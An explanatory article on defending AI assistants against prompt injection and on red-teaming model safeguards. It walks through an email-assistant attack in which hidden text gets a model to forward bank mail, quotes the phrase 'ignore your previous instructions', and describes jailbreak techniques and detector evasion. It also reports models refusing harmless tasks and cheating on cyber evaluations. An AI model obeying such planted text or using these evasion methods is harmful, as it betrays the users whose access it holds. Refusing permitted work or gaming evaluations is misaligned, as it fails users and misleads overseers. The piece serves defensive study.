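In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", calls the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one stream the "original sin" of language models. Developers can put markers around untrusted text, such as an email, to label it as data, but the markers are tokens in the same stream. Training can make the model likely to treat the marked text as data, but the model's design doesn't guarantee that it will.

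Whether a sentence is an instruction depends on its source as well as its wording. "Send the invoice to Anna" is an instruction when the owner types it, but only information when it appears in an old email the owner wants summarised. An assistant also can't skip every sentence that sounds like a command. Willison's post *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) gives the example of a user who wants the action items from a colleague's email added to a to-do list. The assistant has to read those requests closely without carrying them out.

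The user is the victim because the assistant acts with her access. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that the owner of an email assistant gains nothing by attacking it, since it has only the access she already has. But an outsider could use it to read confidential mail, write to her colleagues in her name, or delete a warning before she sees it. Bans and identity checks help against direct misuse but not here, because the account holder has done nothing wrong and the attacker may not have an account.

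### Training the model to rank its sources

Developers can train a model to put the user's instructions above anything a tool returns. For two such defences, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, researchers added injected instructions to the training examples and taught the model to keep to the original task. Developers can also try to get the same effect through prompting, without retraining. Spotlighting marks text by its source, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

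These methods are convenient for users, who have nothing to approve, and the assistant keeps all its tools. But the methods rely on learned behaviour, which gives no hard guarantee, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026).

### Detectors on incoming text

A detector is a separate classifier that reads an email, web page or tool result and blocks it if it seems to contain an injection. With a detector as the only defence, the shop owner's request might go like this:

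1. The assistant fetches the supplier's email, including the white text.
2. The detector scores the email. If the hidden line reads "ignore your previous instructions", the detector will probably block the message. The owner doesn't get her invoice number, but nothing leaks.
3. The criminal tries again with a line that sounds like office routine: under new audit rules, customers must forward their recent bank correspondence before an invoice can be processed. This time the score stays below the threshold.
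4. The model reads the request and the email together, and treats the forwarding as a step towards handling the invoice.
5. The assistant is allowed to send mail, so it forwards the correspondence and then sends Anna the number. The owner sees only that her task is done.

The rewritten line follows a pattern that worked in tests in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). One successful injection was worded as a company policy requiring staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. Business email often contains policies and deadlines, so a detector strict enough to catch such a line would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

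Because an attacker can keep rewording the line, as with jailbreaks, Willison considers a 99% detection rate a failing grade in application security.

Data Sentinel detects hidden instructions by prompting a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, the text has probably diverted it. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the second run makes any of the same tool calls as the first, the instruction for that call probably came from the tool results rather than the user. The second run adds computation to every task.

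### What happened when attackers adapted

Researchers have often tested such defences on fixed collections of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, instead attacked 12 published defences with methods they could adjust to each one. Ten of the defences dealt with prompt injection and two with jailbreaks.

The researchers ran automated attacks that generated a text, scored its effect, and used the score to write a better one. In one version, they used reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the attacks. In another, a model repeatedly rewrote the most promising texts. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

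| Defence | Type | Result against automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Prompting | Above 95% of attacks succeeded |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Prompting | 96–98% |
| StruQ | Training | Succeeded in every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Training | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector | Above 90% |
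| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Secret second run | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents handle office, banking, chat and travel tasks while reading text that contains planted instructions. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as few as 1% of its fixed attacks, and Meta SecAlign reported 2%.

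The figures for adaptive attacks come from tests with a well-equipped attacker. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, and their search attack received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A criminal who emails a stranger gets no such feedback, but can download some of these detectors and practise on them. People can also manage with less feedback than programs. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors, taken together, succeeded in all of them despite limited feedback.

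Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. A detector may therefore be worth running on an email assistant, but having one is a poor reason to let the assistant send mail unsupervised.

### How newer models do

Newer models resist the standard attacks much better. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues published tests on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. With no defence except the model's own training, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of 949 trials against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5.

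The researchers warn against reading the zero as immunity, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model. They cite a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every leading model tested. A model can also have a low rate for reasons other than resistance. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the test environment with attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a rate of only 2.1%, but it completed little more than a quarter of the harmless tasks, so it may often have been too weak to do what the attacker wanted.

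Companies report similar results. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but that it scored between two earlier Claude models on safety tests for coding and computer use. Anthropic also tests with external red teams, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which is closer to the method of Nasr and colleagues than a fixed benchmark is.

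### Limits on tools and permissions

An assistant that can only read mail can't forward it, however convincing the hidden line is. The shop owner could give her assistant read-only access and send Anna the number herself. She would lose some convenience, but the assistant couldn't carry out the criminal's instruction.

Software can also set limits for each task. Progent, described in *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), turns the user's request into a least-privilege policy, which grants only the permissions the task needs, and enforces it on the tool calls that follow. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing system, reports that Progent completed 59 of 97 harmless tasks on AgentDojo and that at least 20 of 629 attacks succeeded against it.

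Permissions work less well when the task and the attack need the same tool. The owner's request requires sending mail, so to block the forwarding, the policy would have to allow sending only to Anna. Permissions that look harmless can also be dangerous in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that may only search for files and move them. An injection could still make it find confidential documents and move them to a public network drive.

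*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests permissions by inserting the malicious tool call directly, as if an injection had already fooled the model, and checking whether the surrounding software stops it. The result therefore doesn't depend on how cleverly an attack is worded. This is a good way to test a permission system, which is meant to work even after the model has failed. The protection reduced utility by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use.

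### Confirmation before risky actions

An assistant can also ask the user for approval before it sends a message, deletes data or makes a payment. In the example, the owner would see a request to forward her bank correspondence to an unknown address and would probably refuse.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think user confirmation suits email assistants fairly well, since people expect to look over a message sent in their name. Reviewing it is easy on a desktop screen but much harder through a voice assistant. The researchers warn against exempting messages to the user's coworkers from confirmation, because an attacker may want the assistant to ask a coworker to approve something or ignore an alert. Even a careful user can miss data that an injection has encoded in non-printing characters.

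People also stop reading when the questions come too often. Willison points out that this can happen to experts, and mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

Designers can have the system ask the user fewer questions or ask them earlier. RTBAS, a system described in *PACE* (2026), asks the user only when automatic screening cannot establish that an action is safe. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes an agent that asks for missing security-critical details, such as a payee's account number, while it is still planning. The user then answers before the agent has opened any page that an attacker could have written.

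### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The most restrictive defences assume that an injection will fool any model that reads it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle and apply them to ten kinds of application.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
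|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that nobody foresaw |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside material | An injection can still change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can still get itself misclassified |
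| Dual LLM | One model has tools but sees no untrusted text; another reads the text but has no tools | The reading model can return false information |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside material arrives | As with a fixed plan, the contents of a step can be false |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | It addresses injections in the prompt, including text a user has pasted from a malicious site |

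They expect a fixed plan to limit an email assistant only slightly, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what a stranger has written. A fixed plan is more limiting for other jobs. For example, an agent that answers questions from a company database normally looks at its first results to decide whether it needs another query, which a fixed plan would prevent.

### How CaMeL works

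The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. For the shop owner's request, the program might look like this:

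```
mail = latest_email(sender="supplier")
number = ask_quarantined_model("Find the invoice number", mail)
send_email(to="Anna", body=number)
```

An interpreter, ordinary software rather than a language model, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and passes it to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. This model reads the white text and may well be fooled, but it can only return a value for `number`. The privileged model never sees the email, and no line of the program forwards bank correspondence, so the correspondence isn't sent, even when the hidden line has been rewritten to get past the detector.

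Separating the models doesn't protect the values that pass between them. Suppose the owner had asked the assistant to send the number to the supplier's bookkeeper, whose address is in the email. The hidden text could make the quarantined model return the criminal's address instead, and even a correct program would then send the number to the criminal. Willison's dual LLM pattern had this flaw, and he says the CaMeL paper was the first to point it out to him.

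CaMeL addresses this by attaching tags called capabilities to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. Anything computed from the email inherits the email's tag. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy, such as one that lets the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients. Anna's name passes because it came from the owner's request. The bookkeeper's address came from the email, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the owner to approve it.

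The criminal can still lie in the email, for example by giving a false invoice number, which would reach Anna just as it would if the owner had copied it herself. CaMeL also needs someone to write and maintain the policies. Willison, after two decades in application security, is nervous about any system that asks ordinary users to do this, and hopes for well-chosen defaults.

### What CaMeL costs

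*SecureClaw* reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while the competing system completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their set-up and were promoting their own system, so the score of 29 may understate what CaMeL can do.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a smaller loss with stronger models. They used 112 industrial maintenance tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark, in which a central agent delegates work to four specialist agents. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, presumably because stronger models write better plans. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, is also an author of this study, so the less favorable outside result is still worth considering.

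Most of the lost tasks failed because the program has to be written before the agent has seen anything. An ordinary agent that discovers halfway through that it needs another file can fetch it, while a CaMeL agent can take only the steps already in its program. In some failures, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued unchanged. The same rigidity rules out tasks such as "do whatever Julia's email asks", where the untrusted text is supposed to determine the actions.

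CaMeL also takes work to set up. Its privileged model must know the format of each tool's output in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it to every tool description. *Evolution Under Fire* left CaMeL out of one of its two benchmark comparisons because the researchers could not fit CaMeL's interpreter and policies into their general set-up without replacing the core of the defence. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL checks its policies one tool call at a time, so a long task can run almost to the end, wasting the earlier steps, before the interpreter rejects the last one. Their extension checks the whole program before it starts.

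### Agents that operate a screen

Fixed plans are hardest to use with agents that click and type on a screen, because these agents normally look at the screen before each action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write branches for what might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. A quarantined model then looked at the screen and reported which case applied. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of the steps in a given run were unused fallbacks.

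The paper's main result is that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure counts a task as a success if the protected agent completed it at least once in five attempts, which it did for 62 of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the protection. On a single attempt, the agent completed 31, or 28%. A user who wants a hotel booked once would see a success rate closer to 28%.

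The design stops an injection from adding steps, but an attacker can still influence which branch the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their demonstration, the agent's plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so when an advertisement imitated one, the agent clicked on it and landed on the attacker's site. Capabilities help little here, because a policy can restrict "send email" but has trouble with "click at this point on the screen", which could have almost any effect. The researchers also tried having a second model check the first, but attacks got past that too.

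### Agents that pass messages to other agents

Protection can also fail where one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL. They asked it to summarise a database of job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

The database agent and the coordinating agent both correctly treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator then put the summary in its message to the notification agent, and agents treat such messages as their user's instructions. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted line and wrote a program that sent the details to both Julie and the attacker.

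The fix gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and makes the interpreter reject any instruction that contains tool output. On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with the two channels.

Software can still have security holes even if every attack in a benchmark fails. Peters-Gill and colleagues report one that Garby, Gordon and Sands describe in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). Suppose a program sets the recipient to Anna, but changes it to Ben if the email is marked urgent. If the email isn't urgent, the recipient stays Anna and keeps its "trusted" tag, although the email's author in effect made the choice. CaMeL's interpreter can miss such indirect influence, and the two-channel version inherits the problem.

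### What the user can see and set

Permissions and confirmations are the layers a user can observe directly. The shop owner can open her settings, see that the assistant may send mail, and switch that off. She can then ask it to send a message and watch it fail. If she allows sending but requires confirmation, she sees the recipient and the text before the assistant sends anything.

She can't see a detector working in this way. A year without warnings could mean that nobody attacked her, that the detector missed every attack, or that the provider never switched it on. She can't see how the model was trained either. CaMeL could be partly visible to her. Its program exists before the agent acts, so the provider could show it to her for approval, as Foerster and colleagues suggest, but she would have to rely on the provider's assurance that the interpreter enforces it.

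The settings page is also limited as evidence. A switch labelled "can send email" proves little if only the AI provider's own software enforces it. It is stronger evidence when a separate mail company enforces the restriction, because the assistant then never receives the power to send. A confirmation box shows the owner that the assistant asked about one message, but not that it asks about every message. Her sent folder can help her find messages she didn't approve, provided the assistant has no permission to delete them.

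## Planning and running a red-team test

A red team may find nothing even if the guardrails are weak, because its members lack skill or because the model couldn't do the tasks anyway. Most of the decisions that make a test informative come before the first attack.

### Stating the claim

A developer's claim that a model's safeguards are "robust" can be tested only if the developer specifies which harm they should prevent, who is attacking, and how much effort they should withstand. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research and colleagues (May 2025), shows how a developer could do this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, the conclusion is that the expected harm from an AI assistant with safeguards stays below a set threshold. The attacker is a novice with little or no experience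 in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said it expected Fable's cybersecurity classifiers to hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red-team experts. It didn't define "hold up", which makes the claim harder to test. Anthropic looked for both universal jailbreaks and task-specific ones, which unlock a single cyber task. A classifier could let one task through within hours and still withstand all universal jailbreak attempts for weeks.

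### Writing the harmful requests

Experts on the harm then write a set of requests that the testers will try to get past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues want the set to cover each stage of an attack, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. A ransomware gang, for example, needs a way into a company's network, a way to spread through it, and a program that encrypts files. Requests about encryption alone would leave the first two stages untested. The team that builds the safeguards shouldn't see the set, because it could end up tuning its filters to those particular requests.

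Some requests are too dangerous to give to testers, since a precise question about a pathogen can itself reveal useful information. A developer can substitute milder requests but must justify this, for instance by showing that it trained the safeguards to refuse them just as thoroughly. When an attack could take too many routes to list, Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are unusually easy or close to legitimate work. If testers can't get the model to do these, they probably can't get it to do the others.

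The model must also be able to do the tasks. Anthropic built its cyber tests from tasks that two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete. If Fable failed one, the likely cause was a refusal or a block rather than a lack of ability.

### Choosing and equipping the testers

Testers need at least the resources of the attacker described in the claim. In the safety case, they can use the internet, other AI models and a cash budget, and can buy jailbreaks on black markets. They know as much about the safeguards as the public will. They can reword a request, split it up, or start with the easiest requests on the list. A real attacker usually needs particular answers in a particular order, so this freedom makes the test stricter.

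Red-teamers also need a reason to try hard. An employee who owns shares in the company may not want to find a flaw that delays a launch, and anyone can get bored after weeks of refusals. Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a wage plus a bonus for the risk they uncover, dropping those who do much worse than the others, and paying bounty hunters only for success. Red teams can't use illegal methods, such as buying stolen identity documents to reopen a banned account, so experts have to estimate how much time these methods would save a criminal.

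### Testing the version that will ship

A red-team result applies only to the safeguards that the testers attacked. This is a problem for a developer that wants a large public test before launch, because giving the public access to the new model would in effect release it. Anthropic therefore had the public attack Claude Opus 4.8 with almost the same safeguards as Fable 5. The classifier was identical, but Anthropic had to train a separate probe for Opus 4.8, which may miss different attacks than Fable 5's probe does.

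Safeguards that change during deployment are also hard to reproduce in a test. In the safety case, the developer updates its classifiers every 24 hours with newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests before the next update, whereas a real attacker might be able to use only three answers a day. Clymer and colleagues correct for this by also updating the classifiers after every three requests a tester gets through.

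### Grading the answers

A jailbroken model may give a vague or wrong answer, so a grader needs something to compare it with. In the safety case, an answer scores 0 if it is no help and 1 if it is as helpful as the answer from the same model without safeguards. Anthropic graded its Constitutional Classifiers++ tests in a similar way. Testers don't see the correct answers in advance. If they did, they could spot the model's mistakes and press it to fix them, which a novice couldn't do. Testers can submit up to once every five minutes, with no penalty for wrong answers.

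Language models usually grade the answers, and an answer's opening can mislead them. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) read a sample of answers that five AI judges had all rated harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal or an educational framing but then supplied the harmful content. One declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics as things "to recognise", so a grader that read only the first lines would have marked it as safe.

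Graders also have to check that the model did the task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Similar cheating could make a jailbreak seem to have worked when it hadn't.

### Deciding when to stop

The developer should fix the number of hours or attempts before the test starts, and commit to reporting every round. Suppose each round has a 30% chance of missing a particular weakness. If the developer makes small changes that don't fix the weakness and keeps ordering new rounds, it has an 83% chance of getting at least one clean result within five rounds. Publishing only that result would be misleading, even though every figure in it was true.

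Tests also stop for practical reasons. Franco abandoned one set of attacks after running out of credit, and a software bug stopped another at 27 of 55 subcategories. Franco reports both interruptions, so readers can treat the affected figures as incomplete. In the safety case, testing has no end date because new jailbreaks keep appearing after launch. Clymer and colleagues instead set a level of estimated risk at which the developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

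### Who should attack

Developers can recruit attackers in several ways, and the weaknesses of each are different enough that large companies use more than one.

| Testers | What they add | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty participants | Many people with different ideas | They may have limited access, and may leave if nothing works |
| Hired experts | Days of work on one weakness, with custom tools | There are few of them, and the developer pays them |
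| Automated attackers | Thousands of attempts, repeatable on every new version | They try only the kinds of attack their design allows |
| Government testers | Experience with several companies' models | They often get little time before a launch |

Bounties depend on participants believing they can win. Anthropic's private bounty for Fable 5 was so difficult that the company continued it as hourly paid work to keep people engaged.

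Automated attackers are most useful for comparing models, because a developer can run the same attacker against each one. Developers can also rerun old attacks to check whether earlier fixes still work. OpenAI reran old attacks on GPT-6 Astra, then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

Government testers don't have to follow a launch schedule. UK AISI tests OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI describes this work as an ongoing collaboration rather than a check on a single release.

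### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

If a red team gets 40 harmful answers in 200 hours, a developer still has to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. Clymer and colleagues use five steps to turn such results into an estimate of added harm.

1. Each tester's work becomes a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards. A tester who needs 20 hours for the first answer and 20 more for the second has a slowly rising curve. If the trick behind the first answer works on everything else, the curve shoots up, which is the mark of a universal jailbreak.
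2. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost. The main test doesn't actually ban anyone, since that would waste the testers' time. It tells them when they would have been banned and adds the delay that a separate team needed to get round the identity checks.
3. The developer combines the curves and extends them into an estimate of E(r), the total time an attacker needs to evade the safeguards for r requests.
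4. Experts estimate how many novices attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time, both with no AI assistant and with an unguarded one.
5. The developer shifts the success curve for the unguarded assistant to allow for the extra time.

The shift in the last step follows a simple rule:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here p is the chance of success after a given time, and Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day with an unguarded assistant. The novice therefore gets the same help from r answers as before, but E(r) days later. The yearly risk is then

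risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from each success, and f(t) describes how long novices persist. The integral is the average chance of success over all those lengths of time. Subtracting the risk with no AI assistant gives the uplift, the harm that the assistant adds.

For example, suppose ten novices a year attempt some harm. With an unguarded assistant, each makes three requests a day and has a 10% chance of success after 90 answers, which takes 30 days. Assume for simplicity that fewer than 90 answers give no help and more than 90 add nothing. If eight of the ten would persist for 30 days, the expected number of successes is 0.8 a year. Suppose the red team's curves show that evading the safeguards for 90 requests takes another 60 days. If only two of the ten would persist for the full 90 days, expected successes fall to 0.2 a year.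 If 0.1 successes a year would have happened without any AI, the unguarded assistant adds 0.7 a year and the guarded one adds 0.1.

### What the estimate rests on

The red team supplies only E(r) in this calculation. Most of the other numbers are expert judgements, and some affect the result just as much. If five of the ten novices, instead of two, would persist for 90 days, the guarded assistant would add 0.4 successes a year, four times as many, with the same red-team results.

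Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say some of its assumptions are false, but a developer can adjust all of them to err on the side of caution. One assumption is that the number of attempts per year stays fixed, though a capable assistant might prompt attempts by people who would never have tried alone. Another is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.

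The argument depends even more on the claim that novices are the only attackers who matter. If the model could also help experts or governments do something they otherwise couldn't, the argument wouldn't cover the added risk. The argument also fails if the test requests don't represent what attackers would ask, or if real novices are better at jailbreaking than the red team.

The developer must also be able to react in time. In a simulation with example numbers, a universal jailbreak appeared after launch and the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a promise to respond within one month would be good enough. But the delay exists only because the simulated attack takes weeks or months of work with the model. A one-month response would come too late for harm that takes a few requests or a few days, and the paper leaves this problem open. The method suits a slow project such as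 making a weapon much better than a quick task such as writing a single piece of malicious code.

### How Fable 5 did before release

The June 2026 tests of Fable 5 are a useful example because Anthropic described the attackers and their limits as well as the results. All the tests concerned cybersecurity.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5.4% of tasks completed |
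| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, two task-specific ones |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two efforts of about five days each | A working Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on ransomware | No success |
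| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks, single requests | No harmful request answered |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single requests, then some multi-step attacks |

The automated attacker was a version of Claude Opus 4.7 that Anthropic had trained not to refuse. It could break a task into small pieces and, when a safeguard blocked it, return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* gives its success rate as 5.4% against Fable 5, 56.6% against Opus 4.8 with that model's ordinary safeguards, and 73% against Opus 4.7.

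The comparison is strong evidence that the new safeguards stopped this attacker much more often. The 5.4% figure is harder to interpret. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, which SC Media quotes, that most of the tasks were simple, sometimes just encrypting files on a remote server, and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more realistic tasks. Simple tasks are easy to pass off as legitimate work, so the figure may overstate the danger. It may also understate the danger, because an attacker built on a newer model, or a person with a new idea, might do better.

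The public bounty's 100,000 attempts took about 1,000 hours, an average of 36 seconds each, so many must have been quick variations rather than new ideas. Participants worked through a website without direct access to the model's programming interface, so they couldn't automate their attacks on a large scale. Unlike Anthropic's own attacker, they also couldn't go back after a block. Anthropic acknowledges both limits. The two jailbreaks participants found worked only on simpler tasks with legitimate uses.

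A few experts at Trajectory Labs, who had more time, used custom software and many attempts to get the guarded Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. They developed the method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. They spent about five more days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique, but found no universal jailbreak with it.

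UK AISI tested the final safeguards and made the fastest progress. Within a few hours, its red team found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the testers could sometimes get the model to use tools to carry out several steps of an attack. They couldn't yet get it to complete long attacks reliably, and they were still testing when Anthropic released the model.

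UK AISI cautioned that these were interim results from a short testing period. Its testers also had to adapt their methods to long tasks with tools. For these reasons, it said the time they took doesn't measure how robust Fable is relative to other models. Still, the results bear on Anthropic's claim that the classifiers would hold up for several days. The classifiers failed within hours if an answer to a single harmful question counts as failure, but they lasted through the reported period if only a complete attack counts.

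After Fable's suspension in June, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and the strengthened safeguards. According to Anthropic, the center agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is compatible with UK AISI's results, since very strong safeguards can still have gaps. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that such protections are "speed bumps rather than barricades".

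### An outside test with broader questions

Franco, who works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 without special access and later added Fable 5.1. The test used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from insults and misinformation to child safety. An uncensored open model wrote most of the attacks, and no human expert took part while the attacks ran.

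Franco compared four kinds of attack. In a tree search, the attacking model tries several prompts, develops the promising ones and drops the rest. In repeated rewriting, it revises one prompt after each refusal. Persuasion rewords the request once, for example by presenting it as research, without feedback. Fixed disguises include ciphers and role-play templates.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
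|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated rewriting (incomplete) | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not run |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

The 5% figure is compatible with the bounty result because the bounty looked for a universal jailbreak, and found none in 100,000 attempts, while Franco counted any single harmful answer in any category. Most of Fable 5's failures were on subjects such as misinformation and insults. In cybersecurity, it gave harmful answers to only 0.6% of requests under tree search and to none under persuasion. Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 11.4% of cybersecurity requests under tree search.

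The grading rule changed the results considerably. The original June version used a majority vote of three AI judges, which put tree search at 11.5% for Opus 4.8 and 6.1% for Fable 5. One judge had marked 99–100% of the answers it saw as harmful, so in practice an answer needed only one more vote to count. The revised study used five judges from different companies and required four to agree, which lowered the figures to those in the table. These judges still disagreed widely, with one confirming 20% of the suspected jailbreaks and another 66.5%.

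The number of votes the rule requires also affects some comparisons between models. On the two attacks that all three models faced, Fable 5 was the most robust regardless of the number required. The least robust model was Opus 4.8 when the rule required one or two votes, and Fable 5.1 when it required three or more.

Fable 5 also gave no response to 44% of the attempts in these two attacks, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the tree-search attempts that got a response, the success rates were nearly equal, at 9.7% and 10.1%. An empty reply protects people as well as a refusal does, so Fable 5's lower overall attack success rate is a real advantage. But much of that advantage could disappear if the developer later makes the model more willing to answer.

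That may be part of what happened with Fable 5.1, which answered more often than Fable 5 and was less robust overall, with 8.2% of attacks succeeding compared with 2.7%. It was also much easier to persuade, even when it had answered. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, and so considers only the direction of the change reliable, not its size. However, the attack success rate for child-safety requests under tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. A provider that relies on its previous model's test results would miss changes in both directions.

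The study could understate or overstate how often these attacks would succeed against a finished product. The judges saw only answers that a first automated scorer had flagged, so they couldn't catch harmful answers it had missed. Franco also didn't model a finished product's system prompts, output filters and monitoring, which would stop some of these attacks.

### What UK AISI found in other models

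UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also records progress. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the newer of two models released six months apart. The institute found large differences between models, so this doesn't show that all safeguards improved that much.

UK AISI's testers developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long conversations where the model used tools. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

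OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100 AI chip. UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the blog of the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. The jailbreaks worked for long tasks and didn't seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

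Fixing the reported jailbreaks was still worthwhile, because it closed routes that somebody had already found. But when testers find another in each new round, this suggests that the safeguards have a wider weakness. UK AISI has also automated part of the search. In February 2026 it published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that it said could generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs later tried the technique against Fable's safeguards.

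### What finding nothing proves

A clean test does set a limit on how often attacks succeed, if the attempts are independent and equally likely to work. If each has a chance p of success, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that fits the result with 95% confidence is the one that would give a clean test only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^100,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.00003, or 0.003%

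The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. For the 2,000 submissions in Fable's private bounty, that is 0.15%, or 50 times the public bounty's limit of 0.003%. That lower limit applies only to universal jailbreaks. Participants in the public bounty found two task-specific jailbreaks, so its limit for jailbreaks of any kind is about 0.006%.

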